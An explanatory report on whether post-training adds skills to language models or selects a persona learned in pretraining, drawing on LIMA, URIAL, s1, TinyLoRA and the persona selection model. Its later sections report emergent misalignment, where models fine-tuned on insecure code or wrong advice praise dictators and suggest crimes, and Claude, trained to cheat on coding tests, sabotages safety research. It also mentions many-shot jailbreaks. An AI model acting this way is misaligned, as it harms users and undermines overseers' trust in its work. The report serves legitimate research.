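# Does fine-tuning give a language model new abilities, or select a character it could already play?

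## How a text predictor becomes an assistant, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, which developers train in two phases. Pretraining, by far the longer phase, trains the network to predict the next token across a very large collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. Post-training is all the further training that turns the resulting "base model" into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In this report, "fine-tuning" means any single step of post-training.

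Researchers disagree about what post-training adds. Some hold that it mostly brings out abilities and characters that the base model already had. Others hold that it adds skills. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good part arises because the two sides do not always mean the same thing by "already had".

### The stages of training

Predicting the next token well takes a good deal of competence. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the algorithm for multiplying large numbers. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs some account of what each of them wants and knows.

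*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens that the team selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a further 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter version, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The team put instructions and step-by-step reasoning into the 100-billion-token mix to prepare the model for post-training. So base models are not always trained only on raw human text, and some of what they can do before post-training may come from data chosen with the assistant in mind.

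A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to help produce InstructGPT, an early assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained the model on contractor-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. One of the paper's example prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career.

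Training on human preferences came next. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. A later method, direct preference optimization, does without the reward model and trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The pairs don't have to come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion.

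Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For example, the model writes out a solution to a competition question whose answer is known to be 204, and a program compares the model's final number with 204. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule-based grader that reads such answers from a marked box. For code, the program runs unit tests. The reward *r* is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails, and the goal of training is to maximise the average of *r* over the prompts and the model's own answers.

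The kind of training that Olmo 3 uses works on successes that the model already produces at some rate, which matters for the dispute. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the update makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, so the training program discards it.

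Distillation has no such restriction, because it is supervised fine-tuning on answers that a stronger model wrote. The Olmo 3 team trained its reasoning model on about 2.3 million examples, most of them worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek made a set of smaller reasoning models the same way, from roughly 800,000 samples it curated with DeepSeek-R1.

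Developers also order the training steps differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning for OLMo 2, while the makers of Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before preference training and added a final alignment stage. Some experimental models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning for the conversational version of Olmo 3 starts from a checkpoint already trained on reasoning traces, rather than from the base model. Anyone reporting a finding about "fine-tuning" therefore needs to state which step it concerns and what the model was like beforehand.

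### The predictor and the character

To predict text well, a model must predict differently depending on who is writing or speaking. In this sense it can simulate people, real or invented, who are called its characters, or personas. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author, with the Assistant as the character whose turns a chat model writes. A base model can already play a rough version of the Assistant if the prompt is laid out as a dialogue with a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model* calls the Assistant at this stage "pure roleplay".

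The model need not settle on one character at the outset. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the game of twenty questions as an analogy. A human player chooses an object in advance, whereas a language model commits to none, and each of its answers only rules out some of the objects that were still possible. Similarly, the text so far leaves a range of possible speakers, and further text narrows it. According to the paper, this describes the model's behaviour and does not imply that the network contains explicit representations of the characters.

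If we distinguish a model from the character it plays, we must also distinguish their abilities. Suppose a story has a tired schoolboy working out 347 × 28. The right answer is 9,716, but a good continuation might well have him write 9,616. That error is the boy's, and a model could need the correct method to make it so believable. Marks and colleagues make the same point with a character who states that water boils at 50°C. The same statement could appear because the author meant the character to be wrong or because the author did not know better.

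Let *a*(*c*) be the model's success rate at some task when it writes as character *c*, and let *A*, the measure of predictor capability, be its highest success rate under any prompt, sampling method and character. By definition *a*(*c*) ≤ *A* for every character, so having the model write as a great mathematician cannot produce a proof that is beyond its computation. A given character may fall short of *A* by any amount. Elicitation (making a model show an ability it already has) can close that gap, while teaching raises *A*. Marks and colleagues describe such a gap in programming, where a base model capable of good code often writes mediocre code because mediocre code is the more likely continuation.

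User preference doesn't cleanly measure either a model's abilities or the character it plays. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This was probably because GPT-3 did not, by default, write as someone trying to help. The smaller model is unlikely to have become better than GPT-3 at predicting text.

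### Two claims in one phrase

The claim that fine-tuning "only selects" combines two claims. The first, about skills, is that the base model could already do whatever the assistant can do. Its best-known form is the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which fine-tuning mainly teaches format and style. The second, about character, is that the Assistant is drawn from the characters the model learned in pretraining, which is the core of the persona selection model. People who accept one claim often accept the other, but neither implies the other.

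The character claim can be true even if the skill claim is false. *The Persona Selection Model* explicitly allows for new capabilities and gives an example. No character in the pretraining corpus knows the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call external tools, so the model must learn it in post-training. According to the paper, the model learns that the Assistant knows this syntax, much as a novelist might research a trade to write a character who practises it. The example is small, but the same reasoning could apply to larger abilities.

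Conversely, fine-tuning might draw on skills the base model already had and still produce a new character. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that it checked its own steps and wrote solutions that read poorly and mixed languages. Suppose the base model would have reached every one of its correct answers within a few hundred attempts. The base model would then already have had the skill, but the character writing those solutions might not clearly match any in the pretraining text. This case is only suggestive, since bilingual people do keep private notes of this sort. An exchange in the comments under *the persona selection model* considers the possibility that much heavier reinforcement learning could produce something that descends from the Assistant but resembles no character in the corpus.

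Evidence for one claim therefore does not automatically support the other. Researchers could show that the Assistant shares its traits with fictional characters without learning whether the base model could have solved a given problem. They would also learn little about which character the model is playing by counting the problems it solves.

### Four senses of "can already do it"

The claim about skills is ambiguous, because saying that a base model can already do a task could mean at least four things.

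In the strictest sense, a model has an ability only if its default answer is right, meaning the one answer it gives when someone poses the task plainly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested models this way on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests, and found that GPT-3 solved none of them.

In a more generous sense, a model has an ability if some prompt gets the right answer from it. Ouyang and colleagues observe that GPT-3 can summarise code and answer questions about it, but needs more careful prompting than InstructGPT does. However, a right answer can come partly from the prompt. Worked examples may teach the model a method as well as call up one it already has, and in the extreme case the prompt contains the answer.

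A task can also count as within a model's ability if at least one of many sampled answers is right. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different answers. Codex, a GPT model that Chen and colleagues trained further on code, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

Finally, a little training may be enough. The argument is that a small set of examples could not have taught the skill, so the model must already have had it. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data, which is hard to attribute to that data alone. Codex, by contrast, trained on 100 billion tokens of code, and Chen and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained GPT sped up training but did not improve the final results. Fine-tuning on that scale looks like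 teaching. There is no obvious point between these two cases where the amount of training stops being small.

The many-samples sense has a standard measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability *p*, and the samples are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

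Codex had *p* = 0.005 on one HumanEval problem, which asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters. The formula gives about 5% for ten samples and 39% for a hundred. In practice *p* is unknown, and using an estimate of it in the formula biases the result. Chen and colleagues instead draw *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the chance that *k* of the *n* samples, chosen at random, include at least one that is correct.

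Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1), and so about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Reinforcement learning then raises pass@1 to 60%. The base model would have needed 92 attempts for the same chance of success. The dispute is over whether the model has learned anything new.

Judged by its default answer, the model has gained a new ability, since it used to fail 99 times in 100 and now usually succeeds. If we allow 256 samples, the ability is not new, because the base model would very probably have produced a correct answer among them. With ten samples, its chance of doing so is only about 10%, which favours calling the ability new. These figures don't settle whether a better prompt could have drawn out the ability without fine-tuning. Somebody would have to try other prompts, and if a request to work step by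 step raised *p* to 0.5, most of the gain was already available through prompting. If we judge by how much training the ability required, the answer depends on whether the improvement took fifty examples or a hundred billion tokens.

The 92% needs two qualifications. First, if sampling gives every token some chance, then every answer has some chance too, and with enough samples the base model "can" do anything. Saying that it can solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated *k*. Second, a model that guessed blindly among a hundred possible answers would also have *p* = 0.01, and therefore the same 92%. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use pass@k at large *k* to find the limit of what a base model can do. Because correct answers can come from guessing, they also read some of the written reasoning by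 hand.

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the 256 samples. Using a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, Chen and colleagues found a working program for 77.5% of the problems by running the tests on a hundred samples for each. When they instead chose the sample whose tokens the model rated most probable on average, without running the tests, they solved 44.5%. Someone who cannot check the answers cannot achieve the base model's 92%, so for that person the improvement is the full rise from 1% to 60%.

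## The case that fine-tuning brings out what pretraining taught

The best-known version of the claim about skills is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the paper's word for turning a base model into an assistant, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write exam papers, forum jokes and helpful answers, and on this view fine-tuning mainly gets it to stick to helpful answers.

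Zhou and colleagues inferred that if fine-tuning largely teaches style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. This prediction is easier to test than the hypothesis itself, but confirming it wouldn't prove the hypothesis, since a few examples might also be enough to teach a new skill that is easy to learn. The result supports the hypothesis only if so few examples could not have taught the skill.

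*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists three other kinds of evidence that researchers have since added: fine-tuning on few examples, changing few of the network's parameters, and prompting without any training. The paper also criticizes the hypothesis for leaving "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, which lets supporters and critics use the words differently.

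### Style and preference

Zhou and colleagues tested the corollary on LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. The examples included 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of fiction and verse from Reddit, 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks, and 200 examples the team wrote themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the team chose and edited the answers so that they all sounded like one helpful assistant.

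Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model that the team had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples.

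Critics considered this weak evidence. The 43% includes ties, where the annotator thought neither answer was significantly better, so GPT-4 won outright in 57% of cases. When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. The team published no scores on standard benchmarks. Critics also pointed out that developers use human feedback largely to make harmful and false answers rare, which a vote on ordinary requests hardly measures. An assistant that insulted one user in ten could win most of the votes and still be unusable.

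Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA's safety on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its answers safe, including six of the ten answers to prompts with malicious intent. They didn't give the other assistants the same test. One group of the researchers wrote most of the 300 test prompts, and another wrote 200 of the training prompts. They acknowledge that the two groups shared some assumptions because they had been in contact.

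A defender of the hypothesis can concede much of this, because the hypothesis is about where abilities come from, not whether a thousand examples will make an assistant reliable. GPT-4 was also a very strong opponent, and its advantage may have come from a better base model. A benchmark of factual knowledge would mostly have measured LLaMA's pretraining. The comparison with Alpaca avoids these problems because both models had the same base. It shows that a small, careful dataset can beat a large one of lower quality, but not that long, careful post-training would have added nothing. It is also unclear how good a "sufficiently" tuned model must be under the corollary. LIMA supports the corollary if 80% safe answers are enough, but is evidence against it if an assistant needs 99.9%.

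The larger problem is that the votes are a poor measure of skill. Many of the prompts asked for things like parenting advice or a recipe, and a voter can prefer one reply to another because it is friendlier or better organised. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that people preferred a small tuned model to a base model more than a hundred times its size. LIMA is good evidence that a thousand examples can teach a model to answer like an assistant, but weak evidence about whether fine-tuning can teach a model to do something difficult.

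Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked more directly at what fine-tuning changes. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how it ranked the token the tuned model chose next. They called the position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

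Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. Across three pairs of base and tuned models with about 7 billion parameters, the team reported that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and words that open a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name and the facts about its weight and length fell mostly at unshifted positions. The differences were largest in the first few tokens of an answer and shrank after that.

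These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are when each writes alone. At every position the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written, so by the tenth token it already had an assistant's opening to follow. If the two models agreed on the top token 77.7% of the time, independently at each position, the base model would reproduce the first 20 tokens of the tuned model's answer with probability 0.777^20, or about 0.6%. It could still write a good answer in other words, but we can't tell from the token counts whether it would.

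Lin and colleagues therefore also tested what base models write by themselves. Their method, URIAL, puts the same text before every question. This text describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three example questions with answers. The examples concern renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. In the last example, the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests something better. The prefix is 1,011 tokens long, and the method involves no training.

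GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its maker's fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70b also averaged higher with URIAL than its fine-tuned version did, 4.74 to 4.67. With the smaller Llama-2-7b, fine-tuning kept a slight lead, 4.47 to 4.33, but the base model scored only 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template, so URIAL's page of text made up most of the difference.

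Fine-tuning sometimes seemed to make the model lose knowledge. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly named Meta, while the fine-tuned version said the name had not changed.

The graders may have rewarded style too. Llama-2-7b scored 3.56 for factuality with a few plainly written examples in its prompt and 4.16 with URIAL's polished examples and description. The polished prompt may have drawn out more accurate answers, or the graders may have trusted answers that sounded better. Lin and colleagues also found open models weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and they write that such tasks may still need fine-tuning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) says that LIMA and URIAL show superficial methods working to a certain degree but do not fully validate the hypothesis.

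### Mathematics from a few examples

In 2025 two teams extended the argument to competition mathematics, where style doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong secondary-school students.

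Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the model on 817 problems with worked solutions. Its AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 79.4% to 94.8%. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained the same model on 1,000 questions, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. They report that its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. The model's starting AIME scores in the two papers differ by ten points, probably because of how it was prompted and sampled, so it would be unwise to compare the gains closely.

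Muennighoff and colleagues improved their model's score further without more training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, a program blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait". The model then often rechecked its work and corrected a mistake. This method, called budget forcing, raised the AIME score to 56.7%, or 17 problems.

Stronger models wrote many of the worked solutions. Ye and colleagues combined official solutions and others by human experts with solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, by a smaller model distilled from it, and by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself. They discarded solutions with wrong answers and favoured those that were clearly laid out and included frequent checks of their steps. Muennighoff and colleagues took all their reasoning from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, though *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that a follow-up version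 used DeepSeek-R1 instead. Both experiments therefore relied at least partly on distillation, which can show a model solutions it would never have written.

Some details of the s1 experiment favour elicitation. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set, yet the model still improved, so it can't have been learning mainly from correct answers. More likely it was learning to write at length, check each result, and go back when something looked wrong. Training on all 59,000 questions the team had collected brought no substantial gain over training on the chosen 1,000.

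Ye and colleagues argue that this works because recent models have already been trained on so much mathematics. By their account, Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice Llama 2's total for all subjects. To test the idea, they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same architecture and size, but its pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, so the examples weren't enough on their own.

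However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Alibaba had already fine-tuned both models, as "Chat" and "Instruct" in their names indicate, and the newer one may have had better post-training as well as better pretraining. The headline results have the same problem: they show that a little more fine-tuning can greatly improve a model that is already an assistant, but some of the ability this brought out may have come from the earlier fine-tuning.

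The content of the examples also mattered. When Ye and colleagues trained models on the same 500 problems with solutions of different quality, the best solutions led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than the worst. The number of examples may matter too. DeepSeek trained a model the same size as s1 on about 800,000 distilled examples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME, well above s1. This suggests that a thousand examples had not brought out everything the model could do. But DeepSeek used a different teacher, so the extra examples may not account for the whole difference, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could do as well.

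### Thirteen parameters

Another way to limit what fine-tuning can teach is to limit how much of the network it may change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this almost as far as it will go. A network's layers consist mainly of large matrices of numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves each matrix *W* as it is and adds a small correction:

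*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …)*V*ᵀ.

*U*, Σ and *V* come from breaking *W* down into its most important directions, and each *P* is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁, *v*₂, …, which many layers can share. The correction can therefore only recombine directions that are already prominent in the network.

Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. On six sets of mathematics problems, most of them harder, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion parameters trained, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full gain.

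It is hard to see how 26 bytes could hold much mathematics. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already stores the knowledge these problems require and only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, applied to reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse under the same limit, reaching 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues attribute this to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. In their reinforcement learning runs on GSM8K, the model tried each problem four times and each attempt was marked pass or fail, so a problem supplied at most four bits of feedback each time through the data. A written solution contains far more information, including its wording and layout, and the model gets no indication of which parts matter.

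There are reasons to be cautious about the 15-point gain. In a second set of results, whose baselines come from another team's evaluation, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, rather than 76%. Much of the gain could therefore have come from getting the model to answer in the way the test expected, which would also be elicitation, but of a less interesting kind. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform as well, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. All of the experiments were in mathematics.

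### Pretraining as a ceiling

Yang (2026), a lead author of s1, draws the broadest conclusion from results like these in the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*. Yang argues that a model could not possibly acquire mathematical knowledge from 1,000 questions, so the ability must already have been present in the pretrained weights. Yang extends this argument to every other method of post-training, including reinforcement learning and distillation, and concludes that no amount of post-training "can elicit a capability that was never acquired during pretraining" and that pretraining therefore sets the limit on what a model can do.

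If eliciting an ability means bringing out one the model already has, the quoted words are true by definition. The substantive claim is that post-training can only elicit abilities, which means it can bring the Assistant's success rate closer to *A*, the model's best, but can't raise *A*.

The small experiments show that the improved model differs from the original by a small amount of information, but not that the original would ever have produced the improved behaviour. For example, a tax program with a plus sign where there should be a minus gets the bill wrong for everyone who claims a deduction, and changing one character fixes it. Nearly all of the working program was there before the change, but running the old version more often would never have produced a correct bill for those people.

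Unlike the tax program, a language model samples its answers at random, so it may sometimes do the right thing before anyone trains it to. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, the model already solved at least three quarters of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, so the case for elicitation is good there. But 26 bytes is only the size of the resulting change, and finding even a tiny change can take a lot of feedback. To find those 13 numbers, the training run used about 90,000 graded attempts, with four attempts at each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes through the data.

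For s1 the evidence is less clear. The team took 384 of its 1,000 training questions from sources that it trusted to need no further filtering. It chose the other 616 from questions that neither Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct nor the 7-billion-parameter version had solved. But a model that fails a problem once may solve it on the fiftieth attempt. The team also sampled the original model 64 times per problem and took the most common answer, which still scored below s1. This doesn't settle the matter, because a majority vote can hide rare successes. If the right answer turns up in 10 of 64 attempts and one wrong answer in 20, the vote picks the wrong answer, although the model can find the right one.

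Yang's premise about the 1,000 questions holds better for some abilities than for others. A thousand solutions, half of them wrong, could hardly teach geometry to a model that had learned none. But they could teach a general habit, such as checking each step before going on, because such a habit is simple to describe and useful on almost every problem. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was surely trained on text in which people correct themselves. In the example that Ye and colleagues print, though, it failed to correct its own false statement, while the fine-tuned model rechecked a conversion of minutes into hours. If the original model almost never checked its work when solving problems, it is fair to say that fine-tuning taught it to, even though it had already learned all the mathematics involved.

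Another part of the dissertation is in tension with the ceiling. Yang took Llama 3 8B, a finished base model, and continued training it on synthetic text about 265 articles and books. Its accuracy on questions about them, answered without access to the texts, kept rising as the synthetic text grew to 455 million tokens. The model therefore gained new knowledge after its original pretraining. Yang can reply that it gained facts rather than general capability, and that this was continued pretraining, not post-training. However, Yang also remarks that a model could trivially improve its basic capability by distilling from a stronger teacher, and developers often use distillation in post-training.

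Whether pretraining sets the ceiling on a model's abilities therefore depends partly on what counts as pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and step-by-step reasoning into the second stage of Olmo 3's base training, so any skill the model learned from that material counts as a product of pretraining. If they had saved the material for fine-tuning, the same skill might have counted as evidence against the ceiling.

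## The case that fine-tuning selects a character

The other claim about fine-tuning, known as the persona selection model, is that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and post-training selects which of them speaks in the Assistant's turns. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe it in *the persona selection model*, a February 2026 essay, but don't claim the idea is original. They credit, among others, Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who each published a version in 2022; Shanahan and colleagues (2023), who drew the comparison with the game of twenty questions; and nostalgebraist (2025).

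### Training examples as evidence

A base model that reads a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" has to guess what sort of character the Assistant is. It could be helpful, rude or manipulative, and pretraining has in effect given each possibility a probability, called its prior. Every training example then pairs a prompt *x* with an answer *y*. Characters who would probably have given that answer gain probability, and characters who would probably have answered differently lose it. Marks and colleagues describe this in words, but it is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

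P(*c* | *x*, *y*) = P(*c*) · P(*y* | *x*, *c*) / Σ P(*c*′) · P(*y* | *x*, *c*′).

P(*c*) is the prior probability of character *c*, P(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the chance that this character would answer *x* with *y*, and the sum runs over all the characters.

Suppose there are only three candidates: an expert with a prior of 5%, an average writer with 80% and a careless writer with 15%. They give a careful answer with probability 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 respectively. After one careful example, the expert's probability is 0.05 × 0.9 divided by (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.05), which is 0.045 / 0.2925, or about 15%. Repeating the calculation gives the following figures.

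| Careful examples | Expert | Average writer | Careless writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 82% | 3% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 0.01% |

The first example mostly rules out the careless writer. Each later example triples the odds of the expert over the average writer. The chance that the model's next answer is careful rises from 29% to 86%, although none of the three characters becomes more careful. That chance can't exceed 90%, because the expert is careful only 90% of the time.

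A character whose prior is exactly zero stays at zero, because the rule only multiplies. But a very small prior can grow quickly. If an obscure character is three times as likely as the rest of the cast to produce each example, thirteen examples raise its probability from one in a million to more than half. Selection can therefore produce an Assistant that hardly ever appeared in the base model's output, which makes it difficult to tell from the model's behavior whether training selected an existing character or created a new one.

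Training still leaves a distribution over Assistants, which the text of a conversation narrows further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, prompts containing many exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. These exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. The URIAL prompt of Lin and colleagues, which turned base models into decent assistants with three worked examples, would be a benign case of the same effect.

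### A strict version and a looser one

Taken literally, the rule implies that fine-tuning is conditioning. Training changes the weights P(*c*) but not the characters themselves, so the tuned model is still a pure predictor of text, but with better information about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues discuss this view and consider it somewhat too strong.

For example, no character in the corpus writes the tool-calling syntax of Anthropic's models, so P(*y* | *x*, *c*) is practically zero for every character, and reweighting alone could not teach it. The essay defends the looser view, in which training can also change what the Assistant knows and does, provided that the model still treats the Assistant as a character. In its summary of *the persona selection model*, Anthropic describes this limit vaguely, as refinements that stay "roughly within the space of existing personas".

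The looser view is easier to believe, but it rules out much less. In the example above, a model that gave careful answers 97% of the time would refute the strict view but not the looser one, under which the expert could have improved. The looser view still predicts that if training teaches the Assistant one habit, the Assistant will also acquire the traits that tend to go with that habit in the people and characters of the corpus.

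### One habit brings others with it

The best-known evidence for such bundles predates the essay. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised dictators and recommended crimes. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), malicious answers made up 20% of samples on eight questions the team had selected and 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, and that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it.

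Betley and colleagues also ran a control that matters more to the theory than the effect itself does. They kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The model learned to write the same code in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the difference.

Bayes' rule explains this result. A saboteur is much more likely than a helpful programmer to slip a security hole into a stranger's application, so an unrequested hole is evidence for the saboteur. When a teacher asks for vulnerable code, both would supply it, so the example favours neither. Developers now use this effect in a technique called inoculation prompting. If they can't remove some bad behaviour from the training data, they change the prompts to ask for it. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it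 to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, and that asking for the cheating during training prevented this. The company compares the difference to that between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that other flawed training data can cause the same broad misalignment as insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any single field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model tuned on bad advice about cars suggested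 robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues obtained the same effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in one field at a time, and it too became misaligned in many cases. Some of the retrained models named a character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". The training data is a less likely source of the malice here, because a grader's score carries much less information than six thousand written answers, which might have conveyed a malicious tone. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Morris and colleagues reasoned similarly from their 13 trained parameters.

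Other experiments used training data that wasn't malicious. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For instance, it said there were 38 US states. Another model was trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but it behaved like the evil Terminator of the first when told that the year was 1984, when that film is set. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When asked to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. This fits an account in which any text about the Assistant is evidence of what it is like, whether or not the Assistant wrote it.

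### Character features inside the network

If fine-tuning selects characters, the network should contain some trace of them before fine-tuning begins. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a concept or trait. They can then make the trait stronger or weaker by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering.

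To find such directions, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features. Next they compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Ten had particularly strong effects on misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary documents mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

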